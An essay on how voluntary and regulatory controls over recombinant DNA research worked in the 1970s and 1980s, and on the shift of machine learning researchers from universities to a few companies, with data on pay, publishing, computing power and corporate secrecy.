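Investigations by UCSF and the NIH ended in "no further action". The NIH was harsher with Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, an open critic of the Guidelines. In the same period, an environmental group discovered that he had no formal safety agreement on file with the NIH. His grants for recombinant DNA work were on hold for five months before investigators concluded that his laboratory had complied throughout. He seems to have lost more research time over missing paperwork than the UCSF group lost over a real violation.

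The other case came in 1980, when Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without permission. He resigned as head of his department, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach the report on his conduct to new grant applications. LeRoy Walters, a former member of the RAC, argues in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that researchers were likely to obey the Guidelines because a breach could endanger their funding. Cline's punishment supports this argument. But Cline acted deliberately and lied to his patients, whereas UCSF's breach began by accident and harmed nobody. The NIH also didn't know about the registered letters when it judged UCSF, which partly explains the light penalty.

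Members of a National Academy of Sciences committee came close to demanding a full NIH inquiry into the breach at UCSF. Fredrickson, still the NIH director, urged them not to, because he feared that supporters of a strict law in Congress would use the demand against the whole system of self-regulation. Fear of legislation had helped persuade biologists to accept rules at Asilomar, but by late 1977 it also discouraged them from punishing colleagues who broke those rules. The same fear had given everyone in the field a reason to prefer silence that spring, because Congress was then debating bills to regulate the research. Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach at that point might have led to a stricter law, although a prompt and open admission might have done little damage.

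The affair did not put off the companies either. In August 1978, nine months after the Senate hearing, Lilly agreed to fund the UCSF laboratories' work on insulin and growth hormone. By then Ullrich had fallen out with Goodman over credit, patents and the plasmid affair, among other things. Ullrich and Seeburg soon accepted jobs at Genentech, which had been trying to hire them for some time and did not depend on NIH grants. The publicity must have been painful, and any loss of respect among their peers is hard to measure, but none of the main people involved seems to have lost the chance to do the work.

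### Human DNA in England and France

Work with rat genes had required a laboratory with controlled air, changes of clothing and monitored waste. The rules for natural human DNA were much stricter and required P4 containment, the highest of four levels, which Stern compares to that of a military biological warfare laboratory. Few such laboratories existed, and civilian researchers could rarely get into them.

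Gilbert's group got bacteria to make rat insulin in the first half of 1978. Within weeks, Biogen agreed to pay for an attempt on the human gene, and it used its connections to get the group a month at Porton Down, a military research centre in England. Gilbert went there with three colleagues, Argiris Efstratiadis, Lydia Villa-Komaroff and Stephanie Broome. Their source material had become contaminated while they were preparing to travel, but they discovered this only after a good deal of work, when they had too little time left to start again. In addition to making the group travel, the containment rule had therefore turned what would have been a delay at home into the end of the attempt.

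That summer, Lilly sent Ullrich to one of its sites in France, where the containment rules were slightly less strict. Contamination during the journey helped to ruin his experiment, as it had for Gilbert's group. Gilbert's group had responded to the Guidelines by going abroad to find a laboratory that met a very demanding standard, whereas Ullrich went to a country with a lower standard. This was possible because his sponsor already had a laboratory there.

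### Genentech's synthetic gene

Genentech's scientists used synthetic genes rather than natural human DNA. Itakura built the genes from purchased chemicals, joining the units of DNA in the right order. A team at MIT had announced an artificial gene in 1976 after nine years' work by 24 postdoctoral researchers, and Itakura reduced the time needed to weeks. The group practised on somatostatin, a simpler hormone, which bacteria in Boyer's laboratory were making by August 1977. For insulin, which consists of two linked chains, the scientists made a separate gene for each chain, produced the chains in different bacteria and successfully joined them on 24 August 1978.

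According to Stern, the Guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA, so Genentech's researchers needed only minimal precautions and could do part of the work in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco. He may overstate the exemption. In November 1977 UCSF had to explain why Boyer's laboratory had not completed the usual safety paperwork for the somatostatin experiment, which suggests that a university laboratory could not ignore the rules. But the burden was far lighter than Gilbert's. The difference was also defensible, because a chemist who builds a gene knows its exact sequence and is less likely to introduce something harmful by accident.

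Genentech had good reasons to choose synthesis besides any wish to escape the Guidelines. Copying natural RNA could teach biologists how cells control their genes, which university groups valued. A synthetic gene taught them less but was enough to make a protein, and Genentech wanted a protein to sell. Its commercial aim therefore led it to the least regulated method, whether or not anyone there was trying to avoid the rules.

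### Did the rules hold?

Cook-Deegan describes the creation of the Guidelines, and most scientists' respect for them, as a "remarkable success", and he knows of only two violations, UCSF's and Cline's. The insulin race offers some evidence that competitors cared about the rules. The UCSF researchers delayed their work while they waited for a better plasmid, then destroyed valuable bacteria and repeated the cloning with a worse plasmid. Gilbert took his group across the Atlantic instead of quietly trying to clone the human gene at Harvard.

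The evidence for the other reading is what the UCSF researchers did out of sight. They kept the DNA and probably published the sequences they had obtained from it, and Rutter testified that he had worded his call to Stetten so as not to "create a need to disclose". Detection was much less likely than in 1974, when any paper reporting a suspended experiment would have exposed its authors. The Guidelines allowed the insulin experiment and restricted only how researchers could do it. A reader of the *Science* paper could not tell which plasmid had produced the data, so the group could claim priority without revealing the breach.

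On the whole, the rules were effective at limiting where people worked with human genes, but less effective at limiting how fast they worked. This matters less because the breach was not dangerous. Tests reported in May 1977 showed that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest combinations then available, so the forbidden experiment had been safer than the permitted one. Researchers who believe that a rule no longer protects anyone are likely to resent the delay it causes. Cook-Deegan suspects there would have been more violations if the Guidelines had been more burdensome or less flexible.

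The rules may also have affected who won. Stern believes that Ullrich would have finished behind Genentech even if his work in France had succeeded, but that Gilbert might have finished at about the same time. Lilly signed a contract with Genentech soon after the August result and began selling its human insulin in 1983. By 1995 it had more than 60% of the American insulin market.

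## Why biotechnology companies followed federal rules that did not bind them

Eli Lilly and Genentech had to grow bacteria in large tanks, on their own premises and with their own money, to sell the insulin the bacteria made. No federal rule on recombinant DNA applied to this work. The NIH had issued its Guidelines as conditions on its grants, so it could not enforce them by withholding funds from companies that took no grants. Most companies in the field still said they would follow the Guidelines, and by 1981 nobody had found evidence that any of them had failed to do so.

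### Whom the Guidelines bound

The Guidelines banned some experiments and set two kinds of containment for the rest. Talbot, an NIH official, describes both in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983). Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, where researchers worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. For biological containment, EK1 used the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, while EK2 and EK3 required strains that would soon die outside the laboratory, for example because sunlight harmed them or they needed nutrients scarce in nature. Each institution also had a biosafety committee to oversee the work.

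Other federal agencies adopted the same rules for research they paid for. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science, described the limits of the NIH's power in *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981). A university that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to follow the Guidelines in all such research, whoever paid for it, or it could lose the money. The NIH could therefore enforce the Guidelines on the work that Genentech sponsored in Boyer's laboratory at UCSF, but not on the company's work in its own building.

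Maxine Singer, who had helped organise Asilomar, pointed to this gap in a March 1977 talk, reprinted in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977). She called the threat of losing research funds "a powerful sanction" and said that work done without federal money urgently needed enforceable rules. She also thought the NIH was the wrong body to enforce them, since it was a main sponsor of the research.

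A committee of federal agencies concluded that month that no existing law, or combination of laws, would clearly cover all the research. The workplace safety law dealt with recognised hazards, and the hazards of recombinant DNA were hypothetical. The toxic substances law dealt with chemicals, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was unsure whether a bacterium was one. On 9 December 1977 the EPA's head, Douglas Costle, wrote that if engineered bacteria counted as chemicals, all living things might have to count too. Two weeks later the agency published a notice refusing to exempt commercial bacteria and yeasts from the definition. Two environmental groups had also asked the health department to use its powers over communicable disease, but the department issued no regulations.

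### Why Congress passed no law

The first bills reached Congress in February 1977. Talbot counted 16 that year. Some would have stopped the research until someone had assessed the risks, and others would have required licences for researchers and laboratories. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a report for the Congressional Research Service, two got through committee, one in each chamber, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. In January 1980 Senator Stevenson, who had held the hearings on the UCSF incident, proposed a much milder bill. It would only have required companies and others outside the Guidelines to tell the government what they were doing, but Congress took no action on it.

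The main Senate bill began as a Carter administration proposal, which Senator Edward Kennedy introduced in April 1977 and then rewrote. Fredrickson describes scientists' opposition to the legislation in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. In February he had invited leading scientists to the NIH to read passages from the draft laws, including the heavy penalties. Two weeks later, a bad-tempered public forum at the National Academy of Sciences ended any remaining indifference among scientists. They and their societies began appealing to Congress, which became less enthusiastic about legislating over the next year and a half.

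Supporters of a law also disagreed about whether it should stop cities and states from setting stricter rules. The case for urgency weakened in June 1977, when infection experts meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it dangerous.

Most of the scientists who lobbied against a law already had to follow the Guidelines. They had good reason to oppose a law, which would have exposed them to new penalties and perhaps to stricter local rules. But it would also have bound companies, which the Guidelines did not. Company representatives took part in the debate, and the head of Cetus and the head of research at Lilly both testified at the 1977 House hearings, but the companies owed much of their freedom from binding rules to the university scientists' campaign.

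### Faster patents for applicants who complied

In January 1977 the Commerce Department issued an order that offered companies a reward for following the Guidelines. The Patent Office would examine applications on recombinant DNA ahead of others, saving as much as six months, if applicants doing experiments stated that the experiments followed the Guidelines. Some people took the order to mean that the department had excused companies from a legal duty. The US Department of Commerce's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* replied that companies had no such duty.

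The offer let applicants depart from the Guidelines where following them would reveal trade secrets or endanger patent rights, provided they explained why. The department allowed this because the Guidelines required researchers to describe some experiments to the government in advance, and the government could not reliably keep those descriptions private. A disclosure might count as publication, in which case companies would lose most foreign patent rights, as Stanford had, and have a year to file in the United States. The department thought that almost every inventor would rather wait in the ordinary queue than risk this. It also feared that companies would rush their experiments to meet the American deadline.

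The offer made obeying the rules slightly profitable for companies, which no grant condition could do. But it shortened the wait for a patent by only six months, and any company that signed a statement qualified. It also gave no reason for care to a company that preferred to keep its methods secret. The scheme did show that companies might accept the precautions but could not risk describing their work to a public body, and any voluntary arrangement would have to deal with that obstacle.

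### Registering with the NIH

In May 1979 the RAC voted nine to six, with six abstentions, in favour of making the Guidelines compulsory for institutions that the NIH did not fund. Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education, and welfare, continued with a voluntary scheme instead, and the NIH added it to the Guidelines in January 1980.

Under the scheme, a company could set up its own biosafety committee, register its projects with the NIH and ask for approval of new bacteria or plasmids. To protect trade secrets, it could first show its papers to the department's freedom of information officer. If the officer thought the public would have a right to see them, the officer returned them. This reassured companies, but OTA noted that it also let them withhold information the NIH might need, even when officials disagreed that it was secret.

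The most important control was a limit on volume. The 1978 revision of the Guidelines prohibited cultures of more than ten litres unless the NIH had established that the DNA was well understood and contained no harmful sequences. Researchers seldom needed more than that, but manufacturers did, so in practice the limit separated research from preparation for manufacturing. Lilly and Genentech asked to exceed it, although neither legally needed permission. The RAC began reviewing company requests in September 1979, before the voluntary scheme was formally in place. The NIH later approved large-scale production of human insulin, growth hormone, somatostatin and interferon. A company had to return for approval each time it increased the scale again, which many in the industry thought pointless.

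The RAC discussed these requests in closed session. Some members objected to the secrecy and stayed away, so the committee judged the largest projects without their expertise. Losing even one member could change a decision. In another case, an applicant did not mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a powerful nerve poison, and the RAC turned the application down only because one member happened to know the species. The RAC also had no expert on industrial fermentation until January 1981, more than a year after it started judging fermentation projects.

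The NIH had few ways to check what companies did after it approved their requests. It granted some early requests on condition that it could inspect, and it made at least one inspection. From September 1980, each company's own biosafety committee decided whether its plant met the standard, and members of the RAC could visit only to gather information. The NIH could not penalize a company found to have broken the rules. Patricia King, a lawyer on the RAC, said that "voluntary compliance is the worst of all possible worlds." She objected that the committee was endorsing projects without having any authority over them.

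### Cambridge regulates by place

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to recombinant DNA research at the P3 and P4 levels at Harvard and MIT, and appointed a board of residents to study the matter. The members included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker, a former mayor who sold heating oil, and Sheldon Krimsky, a professor of urban policy who later became a historian and critic of the affair. None of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few additions.

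The Cambridge city council unanimously passed a law in February 1977 that required anyone doing recombinant DNA research in the city to follow the NIH Guidelines, regardless of who funded the work. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that the law also banned work that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance No. 874* (1977) set a fine of $200 a day and created a city committee that could visit laboratories.

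The first serious test came in October 1980, when Biogen announced plans for a plant in East Cambridge. The company's lawyer praised the city for choosing strict rules over either a ban or no rules. Alfred Vellucci, a councillor who had led the opposition in 1976, was alarmed. He told The Harvard Crimson that Biogen took no federal funds and so "they can just tell us to go to hell" (*Hospitality, Cambridge Style*, 1980).

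Vellucci was right about the NIH but seems to have been wrong about his own city's law. McKibben (1980) reported in *The Gene-Splicers Return* that the ordinance required everyone to follow the NIH rules, so the council had little power to block a company that complied. But the council had written the ordinance for research, and Biogen wanted to manufacture. Councillors reconvened the residents' board, and one proposal would have barred private firms from P3 work.

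In April 1981 the council extended the law to large-scale work by eight votes to one. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* lists annual inspections, health checks for employees, warning of riskier research, and a professional enforcement staff paid for by the firms and universities doing the work among the terms. Councillor Sandra Graham argued that "you cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves." Vellucci voted against it because he wanted no such work in a crowded city. Biogen had told the city that it would be happy to follow the NIH rules, and it opened its Cambridge laboratory in 1982, according to *From Controversy to Cure*.

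The law imposed inspections and fines, but it did not drive companies away. Boston and Cambridge later became the world's leading centre for biotechnology, and several historians think the rules helped. Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue in *Consensus from Controversy* that the strictest ordinance in the country unexpectedly made the city good for business. Scheffler, in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, also concludes that local rules made commercial work possible, and MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* explains his reasoning. Developers and lenders would fund laboratories only if they knew what the city would allow, and a settled law gave them that certainty. The argument is plausible, but Cambridge is a poor test of it. Biogen's founders included Gilbert of Harvard and Sharp of MIT, so the company had strong reasons to come whatever the rules were.

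Other places followed with similar laws, including Berkeley and Emeryville in California; Princeton, Amherst and Waltham in the east; and the states of New York and Maryland. Berkeley's law specifically covered private research, and Cetus was a Berkeley company. Local law therefore required some of the compliance that federal officials called voluntary.

### The evidence on compliance

OTA reported in 1981 that there was "no evidence of industrial noncompliance". It knew of three violations of the Guidelines anywhere, none of which had endangered anyone. But it refused to draw a firm conclusion, because so few reports could mean either that the rules were working or that people were not discovering violations. The second possibility is hard to dismiss for companies, because hardly any outsiders were checking whether they complied.

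Fifty-one companies had registered biosafety committees with the NIH by 1983. In 1987 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sent questionnaires to the heads of all 312 registered committees, 64 of them at companies. GAO's *Biotechnology* (1987) estimated that only about half the companies using recombinant DNA had registered. But those that had generally reported taking more care than the universities and other institutions that had to follow the rules.

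| What committee heads reported to the GAO | Institutions under the Guidelines | Registered companies |
|---|---|---|
| Health monitoring for staff | 30% | 66% |
| Stricter research rules than the NIH required | 20% | 50% |
| Higher containment than the NIH required | 19% | 36% |
| Encouraged open meetings | 9% | 0% |
| Thought it at least somewhat likely that research needing review went on without the committee's knowledge | 35% | 26% |

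Committee heads were reporting on their own organisations, and the companies that registered were probably the more careful ones. The survey has no data on how the other half behaved. Some of them may have had little to register, since by then the Guidelines required committee review for only about 16% of the research they had originally covered. Even so, the figures are evidence against the view that companies will always be less careful than universities unless someone forces them. The figures may partly reflect the fact that drug companies already had safety staff and a duty to protect their workers, while many university laboratories had no comparable routine.

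### Why comply?

A company with no grants had no research funds to lose, and colleagues' opinion mattered less to its managers than to a professor. Something else must have outweighed the gain from ignoring the rules. That gain shrank as the NIH relaxed them. In January 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with the standard strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used. By early 1981 researchers could do about 85% of permitted experiments at the lowest level of containment, and about 97% no longer needed federal registration or review. In July 1981 the NIH exempted work with the standard strain almost entirely. The rules for large tanks also cost drug companies little extra to follow because, according to OTA, they resembled what the companies already did to keep their products free of contamination.

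The relaxation of the rules cannot explain why companies followed them in the earlier years, when they were still strict. OTA reports that some drug companies lost time because they had to build better containment, and that two European groups gained about a year on the Americans while the Guidelines prohibited cloning the hepatitis B virus. When Lilly sent Ullrich to France, federal law would probably have allowed it to do the work in one of its own American laboratories. Lilly was willing to look for easier rules abroad, but it evidently thought that openly disregarding the Guidelines at home would be worse for it than sending him to France.

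The most obvious reason is that companies feared a law. They had watched Congress come close to passing one in 1977, and a scandal at a company could have revived the effort. OTA expected this fear to fade. It worried that newer firms, which had not lived through that period and were starting behind their competitors, might take shortcuts. The GAO found that half the companies had not registered by 1987, which is consistent with that worry, but the survey did not compare older firms with newer ones.

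Liability gave companies a reason to comply regardless of the mood in Congress. If an engineered organism injured someone, a court would probably treat the Guidelines as the measure of reasonable care. A company that had ignored them would almost certainly be found negligent if the victim could prove the cause of the injury. Following them would help a company's defence but not guarantee success, because courts had sometimes found a whole industry careless. Proving the cause might be hard because bacteria are difficult to trace, though an unusual engineered strain could be traced directly to the company that made it. Liability also matters most to firms with assets to lose, so Lilly had far more at stake than a new company that could simply go bankrupt.

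Drug makers also had to consider the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which required a new application for any drug made with recombinant DNA, even one identical to an approved product. The FDA's manufacturing rules existed to protect patients, so it probably could not have refused a drug because the factory had endangered its neighbours. Still, a company hoping to sell insulin would need the agency's cooperation for years, and it would not have wanted to begin by defying another part of the same department. This mattered less to firms making industrial chemicals, which did not need the FDA's approval.

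Public opinion mattered most to companies when it could delay construction. Biogen needed Cambridge to accept its plant, and promising to follow the NIH rules was an easy way to seek that acceptance. Companies also came to see careless academics as a danger to them. In 1987 Gary Strobel, a professor at Montana State University, injected altered bacteria into elm trees without the required EPA approval. The university's president reprimanded him, and the EPA placed conditions on his future applications. An industry trade association was among those demanding strict sanctions, presumably because a scandal over one release would have hurt every company hoping to release altered organisms.

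Managers' legal and commercial worries explain more of the companies' compliance than any habits of restraint that scientists brought from universities after Asilomar. Many companies did employ people who had worked under the Guidelines, which may have made the rules familiar, and professors who kept their university posts could still endanger their institution's grants. But academic scientists were not always careful. Janet Hopson, a science writer who spent about three months in a university laboratory in 1976, saw sloppy work and wrote that among the young researchers "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules." The GAO's figures also suggest that registered companies had stricter routines than universities, so their scientists are unlikely to have learned those routines in academic laboratories.

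Companies could follow the rules without giving up a product. The Guidelines governed how a company made insulin, and the RAC's role was to let it make more. Companies therefore had much less to lose by agreeing than the biologists of 1974, who had put off whole experiments even though their rivals might have continued. The precautions also protected a company from lawsuits whether or not its competitors took them, so it could comply without waiting for the others.

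### Fredrickson and his critics

Fredrickson wrote his account soon after the revised Guidelines took effect in January 1979. He thought the scientists had begun honourably, but that their caution had provoked a dangerous overreaction. He also thought a law would have been far harder to change than guidelines, which could adapt as evidence arrived and disappear once nobody needed them. He hoped Congress would not revive its bills, whose "medieval features" kept returning. He preferred that the FDA, the EPA and other agencies use their existing powers to regulate companies. He admitted that the NIH still could not fully protect companies' secrets, and in June 1980 he told the RAC that the NIH must avoid becoming a regulator.

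Susan Wright, a historian of science, saw the same events as a contest for power. She reported King's remark about voluntary compliance in the magazine *Environment* in 1980. Her *Molecular Politics* compares the United States with Britain and traces policy in both to struggles among corporations, scientists, universities, trade unions and public interest groups. In her account, the controls weakened because the groups that wanted them gone were gaining influence, helped by worries about foreign competition. Krimsky's criticism goes back to Asilomar, which he had faulted for leaving commercial uses off the agenda, an omission that carried over into the Guidelines. His board in Cambridge had meanwhile shown that residents with no scientific training could write a workable rule that covered companies too.

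The order of events gives Fredrickson some support. The experts at Falmouth judged the standard bacteria harmless in 1977, before any company had a product to scale up, and later experience supported their judgment. Wright's account better explains why officials left companies outside the rules. The RAC had voted for compulsory rules, Cambridge had shown that such rules were practical, and Stevenson's bill would have required only notification. New evidence about *E. coli* could justify lighter precautions, but it did not justify exempting companies from precautions that universities had to follow.

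By 1981 some scientists wanted universities to be as free as companies. Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code for everyone, with no penalties. The RAC rejected this and voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 to keep the rules compulsory for institutions with NIH money. The government never extended this requirement to privately funded companies. Third World Network (2020), a campaigning organisation, warned that companies without public funds for genetic engineering could still devise their own safety rules, unless they handled certain listed pathogens.

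## The movement of machine learning researchers into companies

Boyer and Cohen kept their university posts when they went into business, but many leading academics in machine learning gave up full-time university work to work at companies. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.

The best-known move was that of Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, from the University of Toronto to Google. In 2012 they won an annual competition for programs that recognise what is in a photograph. Their program, AlexNet, made far fewer errors than earlier ones. A year later Hinton sold a start-up from his laboratory to Google, and all three went to work there. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) treats the sale as an early sign of a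 much wider shift. Yann LeCun stepped back from full-time work at New York University to run AI research at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI at Google's cloud business. Some companies hired many people from one laboratory at once. Uber "cleaned out" a robotics laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University in 2015, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018).

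### Counting the researchers

Earlier studies of this migration mostly tracked researchers through their papers, so anyone who stopped publishing dropped out of the data. Akcigit and colleagues linked researchers' papers to US Census Bureau payroll records, which let them follow 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021, whether or not they kept publishing.

Their definitions are broad. An AI researcher is anyone who publishes most often in artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, pattern recognition, natural language processing, data science or mathematical optimisation. Industry means any main job outside universities, professional schools, and business and computer training schools. A computer scientist who goes to work for a hospital or a bank therefore counts as having moved to industry. Company engineers who have never published are not included. Pay is in 2015 dollars.

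| AI researchers in the United States | 2001 | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Share working in industry | 48% | 68% (2019) |
| Pay at the threshold of the top 1%, industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million (2021) |
| Pay at the threshold of the top 1%, universities | $301,000 | $392,000 (2021) |
| Pay at the threshold of the top 10%, industry | $236,300 | $517,300 (2021) |
| Pay at the threshold of the top 10%, universities | $183,500 | $185,700 (2021) |
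| University researchers under 40 who left for industry that year | 3.1% | 6.6% (2021) |

The number of machine learning researchers at universities grew from about 3,800 in the early 2000s to about 12,000 around 2020, while the number in industry grew faster, from about 3,500 to 22,500. Most of those who left universities were young. In 2021, only 1.1% of university researchers aged 40 or over moved to industry.

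After 2017, young researchers left universities for large, established firms at a higher rate, while the rate of moves to smaller or newer firms stayed flat. Akcigit and colleagues link the change to the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published that year and that improved steadily with more data and computing power. The timing fits, but their definition of an established firm may exaggerate the jump, because it requires a firm to be at least 20 years old and Google, founded in 1998, reached that age in 2018.

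The records cover only the United States and end before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they don't include the hiring rush that followed.

### Where new PhDs go

In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied a larger and more international group of about 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences, and matched their names to profiles on a professional networking site. Three years after finishing a PhD, 39% of the 2005 cohort worked in industry, compared with 53% of the 2020 cohort, the latest reported. Between those cohorts, the share in tenure-track posts, which can lead to a permanent professorship, fell from 26% to 15%. The share at six big technology firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) rose from 5% to 11%.

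These trends could just reflect a change in students' tastes. To find out whether companies were seeking out talented researchers, Miserocchi and colleagues used submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes every submission with its reviews and the final decision. They compared the later careers of about 18,000 researchers who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020, based on whether that paper was accepted.

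Accepted authors had better reviews than rejected authors, and more of them already worked at the big firms. The researchers therefore excluded anyone already at a big firm and gave extra weight to rejected authors whose reviews, backgrounds and earlier jobs resembled those of the accepted authors, until the group averages matched. They could not compare papers just above and just below a pass mark, because ICLR's editors do not apply one.

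Acceptance raised an author's chance of working at one of the six firms by about 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two years. Among students and postdoctoral researchers, the effect reached 9.4 points in the third year. Even after the reweighting, accepted papers had slightly higher average scores, so some of the effect may reflect better work rather than acceptance itself. Still, the effect suggests that companies rely on academic reviewers' judgement when hiring. Students who want a company job therefore need the good opinion of other scientists, though they may not need it in the same way once hired.

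### Fewer papers, more patents

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left for industry with others who moved between universities, because both groups had been willing to change jobs. Before the move, the two groups' output followed similar trends. Three years afterwards, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison, and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year. Their patents rose by 530%, but from only about 0.06 a year, so they still averaged fewer than one every two years.

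Miserocchi and colleagues reached a similar answer with different data. They compared people who joined the six big firms with people who took tenure-track jobs. Five years later, the first group was publishing 46% fewer AI papers and 65% fewer papers in other areas of computer science. They estimated from this that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing from the public record, along with nearly 2,000 in the rest of computer science. They caution that the estimate could be too high or too low. Researchers who hoped for a company job may have published unusually fast beforehand, which would exaggerate the later fall. But some might have kept increasing their output if they had stayed, in which case the estimate understates the loss.

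The estimated thousand papers are few compared with the roughly 258,000 AI publications that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted for 2024. But the estimate covers leading conferences and excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not among the six firms. The missing authors had also been publishing AI papers faster than those who took tenure-track jobs.

Studies conflict on how moving to industry affects the quality of researchers' work. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the big firms became relatively more likely to write a highly cited AI paper, even as their total output fell. Jurowetzki, Hain and two co-authors found in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) that the work of people who moved to industry tended to become less novel and less influential. The two teams studied different people, and a researcher at Google with a great deal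 of computing power may well write a few very influential papers even if the typical researcher who moves to industry does not.

For voluntary restraint, the number of papers matters more than their quality, because publication would have exposed anyone who broke the 1974 moratorium. Companies pay their researchers whether or not they publish, and can use a result in a product without publishing it first. Researchers elsewhere may see the product without learning how the company made it.

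### Pay, computing power and data

By 2021 the annual pay gap between the top 1% in industry and the top 1% in universities had grown from $294,000 to about $1.5 million. The true gap is larger, because the payroll records omit unexercised share options and any gains on shares that employees hold. Most people earned far less. Between 2011 and 2021, men doing AI research in industry earned about $158,000 a year on average and women about $113,000. In universities, men earned about $93,000 and women about $77,000.

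Reported offers have since become far larger. According to *Why sky-high pay for AI researchers is bad*, Meta offered one researcher, the co-founder of a start-up, $250 million over four years. A press report quoted in Parekh's newsletter post *AI* compares the $4,205 a month that Harvard pays a computer science doctoral student with company salaries that "can easily start at $1 million." These are the offers that journalists hear about, and no survey as thorough as the Census study covers 2025 or 2026. The offers do show how much a few companies will pay for a particular person, and this willingness to pay gives that person some bargaining power.

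A professor who wanted to study the largest models had good scientific reasons to join a company, even without a pay rise. Modern AI research needs large collections of data and thousands of specialised chips, which universities could seldom afford. Google was training neural networks on clusters of about 16,000 processors as early as 2011. *Why sky-high pay for AI researchers is bad* reports that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on building AI in 2025, and forecasts $650 billion for 2026.

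In this respect the move differed from the one in biology, where a university laboratory could do much the same experiments as a company. Biologists who went into business could do the work there, and the colleagues they left behind could still do it at the university. Someone who leaves a frontier AI company (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time) takes knowledge and experience but not the chips needed to train such models.

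### A large profession and a handful of builders

AI research has become a very large profession. Using figures from the data firm Zeki, Stanford HAI counted more than half a million leading AI authors and inventors in 21 countries in 2025, not including China. About 220,000 were in the United States, and India and Germany had around 50,000 each. NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, drew about 26,000 people that year, compared with about 150 at Asilomar. Universities still produce most of the research papers. Among 2024 AI publications for which Stanford HAI could identify the authors' employers, 68% came from academia and 11.5% from industry.

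Companies made 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, universities made one, and collaborations and other bodies made the rest. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42. These figures come from Stanford HAI, which uses a list of notable models chosen by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry.

Not every notable model is among the strongest, so even fewer companies are at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* refers to "a handful of companies and research labs" without setting a threshold. Computing power gives a firmer count. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) names the five developers with the most in 2025 and 2026, all American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. It also reports that the leading Chinese developers compete in capability with fewer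 resources. In late 2026 the frontier probably consists of about five American companies and a few Chinese ones, though including developers of slightly weaker models would make the list longer.

Scarce hardware does not permanently limit which companies can compete. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had between 20% and 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory had roughly another 15%, which leaves more than half with others. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, so a newcomer with enough money could in principle do the same. The cloud companies could refuse to supply a customer, a power a little like the one Stanford held through its patent, but like Stanford they earn more if they don't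 refuse.

Because model building is concentrated, only a small number of companies would have to agree to suspend training of the strongest models. In biology, by contrast, commerce had increased the number of parties who would have to agree. But the machine learning profession is large, so an agreement not to pursue some cheap and dangerous technique would need the cooperation of researchers all over the world, most of whom have never met.

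### What companies stopped publishing

For years companies attracted academics partly by letting them publish. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and competitors built on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back papers on generative AI that it considered strategic for six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several members of staff before they could publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

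The rules covered more than valuable methods. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, which summarises the same report, mentions that DeepMind also held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and had updated its policies to protect its teams' ability to publish.

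Other companies have also become more secretive, though their internal rules are less well known. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosed the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their largest models. In 2020, about as many notable models came with their training code as without it. In 2025, companies and other developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, and only four with fully open code.

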